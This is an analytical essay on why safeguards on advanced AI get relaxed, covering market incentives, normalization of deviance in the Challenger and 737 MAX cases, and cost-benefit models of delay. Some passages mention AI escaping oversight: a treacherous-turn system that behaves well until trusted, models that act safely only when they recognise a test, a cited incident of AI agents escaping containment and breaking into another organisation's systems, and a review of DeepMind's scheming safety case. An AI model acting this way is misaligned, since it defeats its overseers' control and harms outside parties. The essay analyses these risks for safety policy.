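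Customers often want safety, and competition then favours it. Trout gives the example of chatbots presenting invented claims as fact. This fault keeps them out of high-stakes work such as core financial services, so the company that fixed it would gain a large advantage. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) formalises a related case, in which a model provider and the firms that build on its model each choose how much to spend on safety to maximise profit. Safety problems cost these firms more as their customers use the model more, so they have a commercial reason to spend something on safety.

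Companies get little reward for reducing the risk of rare catastrophes, because a customer cannot tell whether a company has cut a 0.1% risk in half. Trout concludes that competition leads AI companies to fix frequent faults and neglect catastrophic ones. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said safety research should get more or much more priority. The share answering "much more" was lower when the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. The survey is weak evidence at best for his conclusion, because it measures what experts think companies should do and not what companies spend.

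Liability is a more serious threat to large companies than the judgment-proof argument implies. Trout considers a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. By his 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay it, but several startups could not. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and concludes that the race for market share distorts decisions at least as much as the inability to pay. This conclusion fits the calculation with a rival better than the calculation without one. But no company could pay for $10 trillion of harm, so Shavell's problem still applies to the accidents that most worry people who hold this view.

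Insurance barely changes the financial calculation. A policy for $20 billion against a 0.1% risk has a fair price of about $20 million, which a company expecting to gain $1 billion would readily pay. Insurers could have more effect by inspecting companies and refusing to cover careless ones. For this reason, Trout recommends compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. He works for an AI insurance company, though he reports that it did not fund the research. He finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. However, according to Shavell's analysis, if insurers cannot observe how careful a company is, making it buy full cover removes its financial reason to take care.

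A government could instead charge each company a fee equal to its expected harm, an idea Trout also raises for disasters too large to insure. A $10 billion fee would make the company in the first calculation keep its safeguard. But someone would have to estimate the 0.1%, and the company would have the best information and a strong reason to argue for a lower figure.

People in companies also want more than money. An executive whose product caused a disaster would lose their career and reputation, and would die too if the disaster killed everyone. Competition alone would not explain why Anthropic launched Fable 5 with an overly broad biology filter, which was an obvious disadvantage in a crowded market. The later relaxation of the filter is weaker evidence, because a profit-seeking company and a conscientious one might both have done it.

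*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a further objection to gradual versions of the view, such as that of Kulveit and colleagues, which is that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people slowly lose power. A serious accident, a financial crash or a hostile electorate could interrupt that progress. The view would therefore hold only as long as the gains continued and the harm went unnoticed.

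Rivals can also agree on rules. On 29 September 2026 the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, although the White House was considering making it binding.

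Whether a voluntary accord can work depends on the kind of race the companies are in. If each would keep its safeguards provided the others did, as in the table above, a public promise backed by outside audits might give them the trust they lack. If a company gains by going first whatever the others do, it can sign and then break its word as soon as doing so is profitable. Secrecy makes cheating easier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes secrecy in its model by letting rivals see a company's new capabilities only after a delay, because companies often run their best systems internally before releasing them. However, in the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, telling teams how capable their rivals are makes disaster more likely, so it would be safer for auditors to publish whether each company had kept its safeguards but not how far ahead it was.

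The accord also leaves out foreign competitors. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that, within days of the signing, the US president turned down calls for joint work with China on AI safety. An American company can still fear coming second to a Chinese one, even if it completely trusts the other five signatories.

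## The view that restrictions wear away through uneventful use

On a third view, safeguards disappear even in organisations where nobody wants to remove them. Staff make a small exception for a sensible reason, nothing bad happens, and the exception becomes the starting point for the next one. In the medical case, suppose reviewers spend five hours on each design, and after every 50 designs without a problem their manager cuts the time by a fifth. Each cut looks modest on its own, but after ten cuts the reviewers spend about half an hour on each design, a reduction nobody proposed as a whole.

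### Three accounts of drift

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the best-known account in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger despite years of damage to the seals in its booster rockets. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organisation that repeatedly breaches its own safety norm without disaster comes to treat the breach as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers knowingly break a safety norm because they expect to gain more than they lose. The company that weighed a $1 billion gain against its own possible losses fits this model. The NASA managers Vaughan studied, by contrast, were experienced, followed procedure and sincerely believed the launch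 was safe. If she is right, the threat of punishment does little to prevent such accidents, because managers who don't expect an accident don't expect to be punished for one.

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained in 1997 why the exceptions tend to go in one direction. He pictured work as moving within three boundaries: the organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, staff have more work than they will accept beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers move work away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff move it away from the second by finding easier methods. Both pressures push it towards the third. People notice money and effort every day, but they may not know where the safety boundary is until they cross it. Backup protections can hide it further, since breaching one of several defences has no immediate visible effect.

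In *Drift into Failure*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker describes how this happens over years in organisations under constant competitive pressure, as each small adaptation makes the next easier to justify. Barrett and colleagues, following the engineer Nancy Leveson, add that an organisation can accumulate several such weaknesses before one event exposes them together. Investigators who fix only the part that triggered the accident leave the other weaknesses in place.

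### The Challenger launch

Each of the shuttle's two boosters had four steel segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, did not expect hot gas to touch the rings at all. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, traced the problem to a 1977 test in which the joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable, but Thiokol disagreed and the design was kept.

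Hot gas first damaged a ring in flight on the shuttle's second mission, in November 1981, eroding it by 0.053 inches. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight. In December 1982 managers at Marshall accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. The programme's rules required a backup for such a part, so a NASA official waived that requirement in March 1983, about a week before the next launch.

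After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. Laboratory tests showed that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA relied on this margin of about 5% and recorded that the problem was no obstacle to future launches. It now allowed a certain amount of damage that the designers had never expected. A safety check for leaks was also making the damage more common. Engineers forced air into the joints, which blew holes in the protective putty and let jets of gas through. In the first nine flights, they had found one damaged ring in the joints between segments. After they raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of flights had damage there.

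In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far, and soot got past the primary rings. Thiokol told NASA that cold made this more likely, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". By NASA's most senior review, Thiokol's 18-page analysis had become a one-page chart that left out temperature. On a flight that April, a primary ring in one of the nozzle joints never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, then imposed a launch constraint, which required the project to resolve the problem or justify flying with it. He waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. The officials above him who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

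In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although its engineers were still looking for a fix. When the commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why he had recommended this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." An entry on 23 January 1986 marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

Four days later, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. That evening Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature for which they had flight data. Both sides later testified to the Presidential Commission about what followed. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. At some point that night, Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights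 under the existing rules. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers came back on the line and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts.

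Before earlier flights, Thiokol had always had to show that its rockets were ready. Lund testified that the company had tried that evening to prove they were not ready, and that he noticed the reversal only days later. The engineers could not have met that standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints had held despite the cold, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

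### The Boeing 737 MAX

Drift can also happen within one design project. Barkett and colleagues describe the 737 MAX, relying partly on a 2020 US House committee investigation. When Airbus announced the competing A320neo, Boeing could either design a new aircraft or put larger engines on its existing 737. The second option was faster and cheaper. If the regulator certified the result as a variant of the old 737, airlines would also avoid paying for simulator training.

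The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down. At first MCAS was a limited system, meant to act only in rare situations with the nose pitched steeply up. During development Boeing expanded its authority and made it rely on a single sensor. Staff assessed each change and found it acceptable. A weak system that almost never acts might safely depend on one sensor, but the final version was much more powerful, and one faulty reading could set it off.

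The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to check this work independently, but Boeing employees authorised to represent it did much of the safety analysis and certification. The House investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns. Faulty sensor data led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

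Boeing had a strong commercial motive from the start, so the case is poor evidence that safeguards wear away without one. The FAA's conduct is better evidence, because the regulator did not profit from aircraft sales. After decades of mostly successful collaboration, the FAA had come to trust Boeing's work when it should have verified the work itself.

### How little a clean record proves

Suppose each use of a system has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. After n failure-free uses, the largest plausible p, by the usual 95% standard, is the value that makes this chance 5%. That value is close to 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

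After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound is therefore 0.3%. If the company goes on to use the system 100,000 times, it could see 300 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the company cannot tell from the record alone.

By the same method, 24 successful shuttle flights were compatible with a loss rate of up to about 12%. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The flights were weak evidence for choosing between these estimates, because 24 successes in a row had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and an almost 100% chance if the managers were. To support the managers' figure from flights alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

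The formula also assumes that conditions stay the same. NASA justified keeping the shuttle's joint partly by pointing to the Titan rocket, which had flown more than a thousand joints without a failure. Even for Titan, that record is consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3% per joint, or nearly 2% for a flight with six joints. Unlike the shuttle's joint, Titan's had tightly fitting insulation that kept most of the gas pressure off the ring. No shuttle had flown below 53°F either, so the earlier flights were weak evidence about a launch near freezing. Similarly, a year of answering questions safely is weak evidence that an AI system can safely run a laboratory.

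A record from a system operating under a safeguard is also weak evidence about what would happen without it. If the reviewers in the medical case have caught every dangerous design among the first 1,000, the absence of accidents reflects their work as well as the system's. The calculation fails completely for a system that behaves well only until people trust it, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, because such a system would produce a million clean runs just as reliably as a safe one.

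### Four mechanisms in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that the organisations building AI are prone to drift however capable their systems become. They identify four mechanisms in earlier disasters and find each of them in AI development:

| Mechanism | In the earlier disasters | In AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Thiokol's engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe | Commercial rivalry and competition with China put the burden of proof on whoever asks for delay |
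| False assurance from past success | NASA took safe flights as evidence that the next would be safe | Developers take good test scores and a quiet release as evidence for the next, more capable model |
| Structural secrecy | Senior launch officials never heard the engineers' objections | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the FAA's certification work | Companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

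Structural secrecy arises when people in a large organisation divide up the work and pass summaries upwards, and important details drop out on the way without anyone having to hide them. The paper's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators there had grown used to handling small anomalies informally, without reporting or analysing them. When a valve stuck open and the instruments gave contradictory readings, neither the written procedures nor the operators' habits fitted what was happening.

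The evidence for the four mechanisms in AI companies is strongest for weak oversight, because the companies publish their safety policies and anyone can see who enforces them. For secrecy, Barkett and colleagues rely largely on public statements by safety researchers who resigned, who may have been unusually dissatisfied. Much of their support for production pressure comes from general work on AI races, such as the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, which cannot show what happens inside a particular company. For false assurance, they cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and broke into another organisation's systems. The incident shows that containment can fail during testing, but it would support the drift view only if OpenAI had weakened the containment because earlier tests had gone well.

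The paper concedes that it has no "smoking gun", since the same facts could describe companies that are learning under difficult conditions. To tell the difference, it proposes comparing successive versions of each company's safety policy. Revisions should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive in wording if its standards are drifting. The relaxation of Fable 5's biology filter looks more like learning, but one change cannot establish a trend.

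AI companies also differ from NASA and Boeing in ways that could matter. Many AI companies have large safety teams, and their staff openly discuss the risks of their own technology. On the other hand, NASA's engineers could measure a burned ring to a thousandth of an inch, while nobody can yet measure an AI system's safety that precisely. NASA and Boeing also had established standards. In a field without mature standards, whatever companies currently do becomes the standard, and staff may have no written limit by which to judge whether they have gone too far.

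### Growing reliance inside a developer

A developer that uses its own models could also drift in another way. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind argued in it that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the stealth and the awareness of its own situation needed to cause severe harm by scheming. The reviewers replied that a system can cause severe harm without scheming, and cited a faulty software update by the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024.

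They then describe how ordinary reliance could weaken control. Teams begin by giving a model low-risk work such as documentation and testing. The model does it well, so they allow it more autonomy and check it less. Eventually they give it senior engineers' tasks, and it writes most of the new software. By then the staff no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice or correct faults. The reviewers call this "functional loss of control" and consider it highly plausible without strong oversight, even if the model has no hidden aims. A later model with hidden aims would face weaker defences.

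Growing reliance can also make a sound safety case out of date. DeepMind meant its argument to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. The reviewers point out that the argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and that developers have commercial reasons to add some of them. For example, a model that understands its situation better can do more useful work unaided.

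The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and constructed this scenario by brainstorming and by comparison with other industries, so it is a hypothesis about what could happen at Google. It adds little independent support to the 2025 hazard analysis that describes similar decay, because Stephen Barrett led both projects.

### Objections to the drift view

The historical cases cannot show how often drift ends in disaster, because all of them did. Suppose 1,000 organisations let their standards drift and 10 of them have a disaster, while 1,000 others keep to their rules and one has a disaster. Investigators would find drift behind 10 of the 11 disasters, although 99% of the drifting organisations came to no harm. Drift would still have made disaster ten times as likely, but nobody could work that out from the disasters alone. Barkett and colleagues accept this limitation, and say they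 chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found drift in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. If drift is that common, most of it must not end in disaster. Drift is not inevitable either, since some organisations, such as air traffic control services, have managed serious hazards for decades with few disasters.

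NASA's managers drew a false conclusion from a similar selection of cases on the night before the launch. They compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had launched at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

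Critics can also dispute the claim that nobody decides to remove the safeguard. Mulloy waived the launch constraint flight by flight, and Mason asked for a management decision. Boisjoly had warned his superiors in writing six months earlier that a joint failure could be fatal. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer", an ordinary business motive. Drift explains the shrinking of the safety margin over four years better than the decision made on the final evening.

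Drift and competition can also combine, because uneventful use lowers a company's estimate of the risk. In the earlier calculation, a company without a rival kept its safeguard when removal added a 0.4% risk. If a few years without an incident persuade its managers that the risk is only 0.1%, removal looks profitable, even though the real risk may not have changed.

Another objection is that organisations often relax a rule because experience has shown it to be unnecessary, and people call this drift only after an accident. The O-ring history suggests a way to tell learning from drift before an accident. Thiokol had predicted a maximum amount of damage, and the damage on the April 1985 flight exceeded it. An organisation that was learning would have treated this as evidence that its analysis was wrong, including for the joints that had not yet failed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission,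 put this point to Mulloy. He replied that the project had blamed the leak test, which was run at too low a pressure and could have missed a ring that was not sealing, and had raised the pressure for later flights. At NASA's most senior review before the next flight, the presentation covered the failed ring but did not mention that the damage had far exceeded the prediction.

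## The view that lifting restrictions is often right

People who hold a fourth view worry more that a keeper will maintain a restriction after the evidence no longer supports it. NASA's managers made the opposite mistake when they kept flying despite the evidence that their seals were unsafe. Keeping a restriction too long can also kill people, but no presidential commission investigates it, because nobody can say which of the dead a faster decision would have saved. If the company in the medical case waits a year and its system was harmless all along, 50,000 people will have died because of a delay that prevented no harm.

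### Deaths that nobody counts

The classic attempt to measure the downside of caution comes from drug regulation. In 1962 the US Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe before selling it. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced about 42 new chemical compounds a year as drugs from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

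The economist Peltzman used sales figures, hospital purchases and expert ratings to check whether the missing drugs were useless, and concluded that the law had kept out good drugs about as much as bad ones. Medical experts' evaluations did cast doubt on more of the drugs from just before the law (16 of 80) than from after it (9 of 94), though chance could explain the difference. Even without the law, buyers had been abandoning the doubtful drugs, which lost about 13% of their market share a year. Peltzman estimated that the law cost patients the equivalent of a 5 to 10% tax on drugs, or $250 million to $500 million in 1970.

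Peltzman's figures measure money, not lives, and they leave out drug safety. He covered safety in a longer study, which he reports made the net cost larger. His figures also depend on a model fitted to 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, and he attributes the later shortage to the law because his model predicted a recovery that did not happen. A comparison with Britain supports him. American companies introduced slightly more new drugs than British ones in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

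Officials have a personal reason to overlook such losses. Regulators have to face the victims of a harmful drug they approved, but not the patients who go without a good drug they blocked, because those patients never learn what they missed. Peltzman doubts that Congress would have passed the 1962 law without thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in Europe, even though the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had kept it off the American market under the old rules. Hospitals may have been cautious for a similar reason. Before 1962 they took about four years to adopt new drugs as fully as other buyers did, and Peltzman suggests that they feared a widely publicised mistake or that their committees were slow.

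This seems to contradict the argument that political pressure favours whoever wants a restriction lifted, but both can be true because people campaign only for benefits they know about. In the medical case, the patients have heard of the cure, so the keepers face pressure from both sides. But nobody campaigns for a treatment the system would have designed if the company had restricted it less.

### Safety through trial and error

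The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky went further and argued that too much caution makes people less safe. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written after the Three Mile Island accident, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that a technology be guaranteed against error before anyone tries it. He wrote that the steam engine would never have met that demand, since first models are seldom reliable and people find their faults by using them.

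Wildavsky's 1988 book contrasts anticipation, which means preventing harm in advance, usually through central rules, with resilience, which means recovering from harm after it happens and learning from it. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only for people who know what harm to expect, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. People often know none of this about new technologies, but wealth, knowledge and good organisation help against almost any harm.

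The theory works best for errors that people can survive. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) says that if the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. For advanced AI, the theory supports both resilience, because nobody can predict well how AI will fail, and anticipation, because loss of control might leave nobody in a position to learn from the failure.

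In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of Wildavsky's book, Short (1990) adds that Wildavsky paid little attention to who suffers from other people's errors. In the medical case, the patients would gain most from a bold trial, while everyone would share the risk of an escaped virus. Short also points out that scientists discover many hazards through research and monitoring, so learning does not always require a trial.

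### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI. They argue that AI will transform society as earlier technologies did, without escaping human control. They want governments to reduce uncertainty about its risks and build resilience against catastrophes. They argue that drastic measures based on the assumption that a superintelligence would be hard to control would make matters much worse.

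Kapoor and Narayanan, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, argued in May 2026 that a restriction needs an unusually strong justification if it is based on expected harm without evidence that the harm has occurred, limits people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They accept that precaution is sometimes right, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they doubt that governments can keep dangerous capabilities scarce for long. Controls on nuclear weapons worked to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and rival states can match the leading models within months. A ban would therefore deny everyone the benefits while stopping attackers only briefly.

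This argument supports letting more people use a system and strengthening everyone's defences. It gives much less support to letting the medical system run its own experiments, because Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people will keep AI under control. *AI as Normal Technology* also describes the outcome they consider most typical and gives no probabilities, so a keeper could accept all of it and still worry about an unlikely disaster. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a technology can spread gradually and still be unlike anything before it, though its author thinks some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right anyway.

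### Bostrom's surgical patient

Bostrom, whose treacherous turn is a central argument for caution, has since made the most radical calculation in favour of speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but will die soon without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that shared human aims could cure disease and ageing.

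His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

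A keeper can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let p be the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces that chance, m the present death rate (1/40 a year) and n the death rate after success (1/1,400). The delay that gives people the most expected years is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r)/(m − n)]

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. With an initial risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

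| Yearly cut in risk from safety work | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Slow safety progress favours launching at once, because waiting gains so little, while fast progress favours a short wait, because the work is soon done. Bostrom also considers a version in which safety research goes fastest just after the system is built, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The medical company already has its system, so this version supports a short period of intensive testing under restriction.

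Bostrom says his analysis does not imply any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less careful developers. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

The results depend heavily on counting only people who are already alive. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader complained that few others would notice how much the conclusion depends on such assumptions. Suppose instead that 10 trillion people would live after us, for 100 years each, unless a launch killed everyone. Counting their lives equally lowers the 97% limit to about 1%. Bostrom left future generations for later work, and in a note on the forum version he advises readers not to fixate on his numbers.

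### The break-even calculation

The medical case needs a less sweeping calculation. A year's delay costs 50,000 lives. Suppose that a year of testing would lower the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by 0.05 percentage points. Testing then saves 0.0005 × 100 million = 50,000 expected lives, and the choice is even. In general, a delay is worthwhile if the cut in the chance of disaster, multiplied by the number of people the disaster would kill, is greater than the number who die waiting. The answer flips when either estimate moves:

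| Lives lost by a year's delay | Cut in the chance of disaster (percentage points) | Expected lives saved by testing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.05 | 50,000 | Even |
| 50,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | Test |
| 50,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | Lift now |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | Test |
| 200,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | Lift now |

The calculation uses how much testing reduces the risk, not how large the risk is. If the chance of disaster is 2% and would still be 2% after a year of testing, the year is wasted. The company might still be right never to lift the restriction, but that is a different choice from waiting a year to test.

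Comparing only a full year of testing with none can also miss a better option. Suppose the first three months of tests would cut the chance of disaster by 0.04 points and the next nine months by only 0.01. The first three months would save 40,000 expected lives and lose 12,500 to the delay. The next nine months would save 10,000 and lose 37,500. The company should therefore test for three months and then lift the restriction, even though a full year of testing is no better than none.

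### Questions for whoever does the calculation

Someone has to estimate the 0.05, and if the company's scientists put it at 0.01 and outside experts put it at 0.1, each group can support its case with the same arithmetic. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, reports their view that estimates of the probability of AI disaster lack the kind of evidence that insurers get from past claims. That objection weakens a confident claim that the risk is tiny as much as a confident claim that it is large.

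The estimate is especially doubtful if the person making it has a stake in the answer, such as company shares, research funding that depends on the danger, or even their age. Bostrom notes that old and sick people have more to gain from an early launch because they are less likely to survive a delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. A 75-year-old chief executive could therefore sincerely recommend a gamble that an impartial decision-maker would refuse.

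A benefit the company has only promised should count for less than one it has shown. If the new treatment has a 10% chance of working, a year's delay causes 5,000 expected deaths, and testing has to cut the chance of disaster by only 0.005 percentage points to prevent as many. The delay may also do less harm than it appears. If patients could not get the treatment until hospitals had finished three years of trials, the company could test its system during those years without making anyone wait longer.

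Much of the benefit may be available with the restriction still in place. If an ordinary laboratory staffed by people could develop the treatment and save 45,000 lives a year, lifting the restriction would add only 5,000. Bostrom makes a similar exception, writing that it might make sense to delay the launch of superintelligence for 50 years if people expected the rate of age-related decline to drop by 90% within five years without it. Kapoor and Narayanan say that a restriction is harder to justify when a milder measure would address the same risk. By the same reasoning, lifting a restriction is harder to justify when the keeper could get the same benefit without lifting it.

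### The value of waiting before an irreversible step

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting before an irreversible step has extra value because we may learn more in the meantime. Their argument concerned the development of natural land, and Fisher and Hanemann (1985) restate it in a two-period model in *Quasi-Option Value*. A similar calculation works for the medical system.

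Suppose the system has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. Connecting it to a laboratory saves 50,000 people in the first year in any case. Over later years, a safe system saves another million people, while a dangerous one kills 100 million. The options then compare as follows:

- Connecting it now saves 50,000 + 999,000 − 100,000 = 949,000 expected lives.
- Waiting a year and connecting it regardless saves 999,000 − 100,000 = 899,000.
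- Waiting for a test that always detects a dangerous system, and connecting it only if it passes, saves 999,000.

A keeper who ignores the chance to learn compares the first two figures and connects the system now, but one who will act on the test's result should wait. Economists call the difference between the last two figures, here 100,000 lives, the quasi-option value.

Irreversibility does not always justify waiting. If the first year's benefit were 150,000 lives, the keeper should still connect the system now. A less reliable test also reduces the value of waiting. If the test caught only half of dangerous systems, waiting would save 949,000 expected lives, exactly as many as connecting now. The real detection rate could be even lower, because some AI systems may behave well only when they recognise a test. The test would be worth nothing if the keeper would connect the system regardless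 of the result.

Fisher and Hanemann warn against treating quasi-option value as a separate benefit, because a correct analysis already includes it. In the break-even calculation, the 0.05 points should include every disaster the keeper would avoid by acting on the test results. Adding an allowance for irreversibility would therefore count the same lives twice.

Learning may also require lifting the restriction, as Wildavsky would expect. In Fisher and Hanemann's example of offshore oil, a company may have to drill to find out whether a field is worth developing. They agree that this strengthens the case for some development, but ask how much is needed to learn this. An exploratory well is much smaller than an oil field. The medical company might likewise learn most of what it needs by connecting the system to a laboratory that cannot handle live viruses, where a failure would be far easier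 to contain.

### How each question can excuse endless delay

Supporters of faster release reply that someone determined to keep a restriction can use any of these questions to refuse forever. That person can reject every estimate, because nobody is completely impartial, and can forbid the trial that a company often needs to show a benefit. They can also argue that there will always be something to learn from next year's tests, and that there is usually a slower way to get part of the benefit with the restriction in place. Wildavsky wrote that if people can't do anything without knowing how it will turn out, they "can't do anything new at all".

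Bostrom describes how a delay could become permanent without anyone intending it. Decision-makers might keep postponing, like a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but thinks "not today" each day. Or, if the decision-makers are always healthy and middle-aged, each group may prefer to wait a few decades, by which time a new group with the same preference has replaced them. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but thinks it could happen if one developer or an international body controlled the timing.

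The break-even calculation is a partial answer, because a keeper can apply it to each extra month. In the medical case, another month of waiting means about 4,200 more deaths, so it has to cut the chance of disaster by at least 0.0042 percentage points to be justified. A keeper who wants the month should be able to name the test they will run, the result that would change the decision, and when that result will arrive. If they can't, the case for waiting is weak, unless the risk is already high enough to justify refusing altogether.

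A deadline would stop keepers from delaying a decision indefinitely, but someone has to decide what happens when it passes. Before 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a drug as unsafe, after which it could be sold. Congress removed that limit, so patients had to wait longer for drugs if officials were slow. If a step is irreversible, automatic release would put safety staff in the position of Thiokol's engineers, who had to prove that a launch would fail. Automatic refusal avoids that danger, but keepers could then refuse just by letting the deadline pass.

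## How far AI can move people who have reason to resist

On the persuasion view, a capable system could talk a keeper out of refusing, whatever deadlines and defaults the company has set. The AI-box games showed that one person can do this to another through text, but not how often it would happen. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran experiments with thousands of participants to measure how persuasive real AI models are. The results give a fair idea of how far current models can move an ordinary person in one conversation and what helps people resist.

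### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the team work at Oxford University or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and used models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the first three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI model. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

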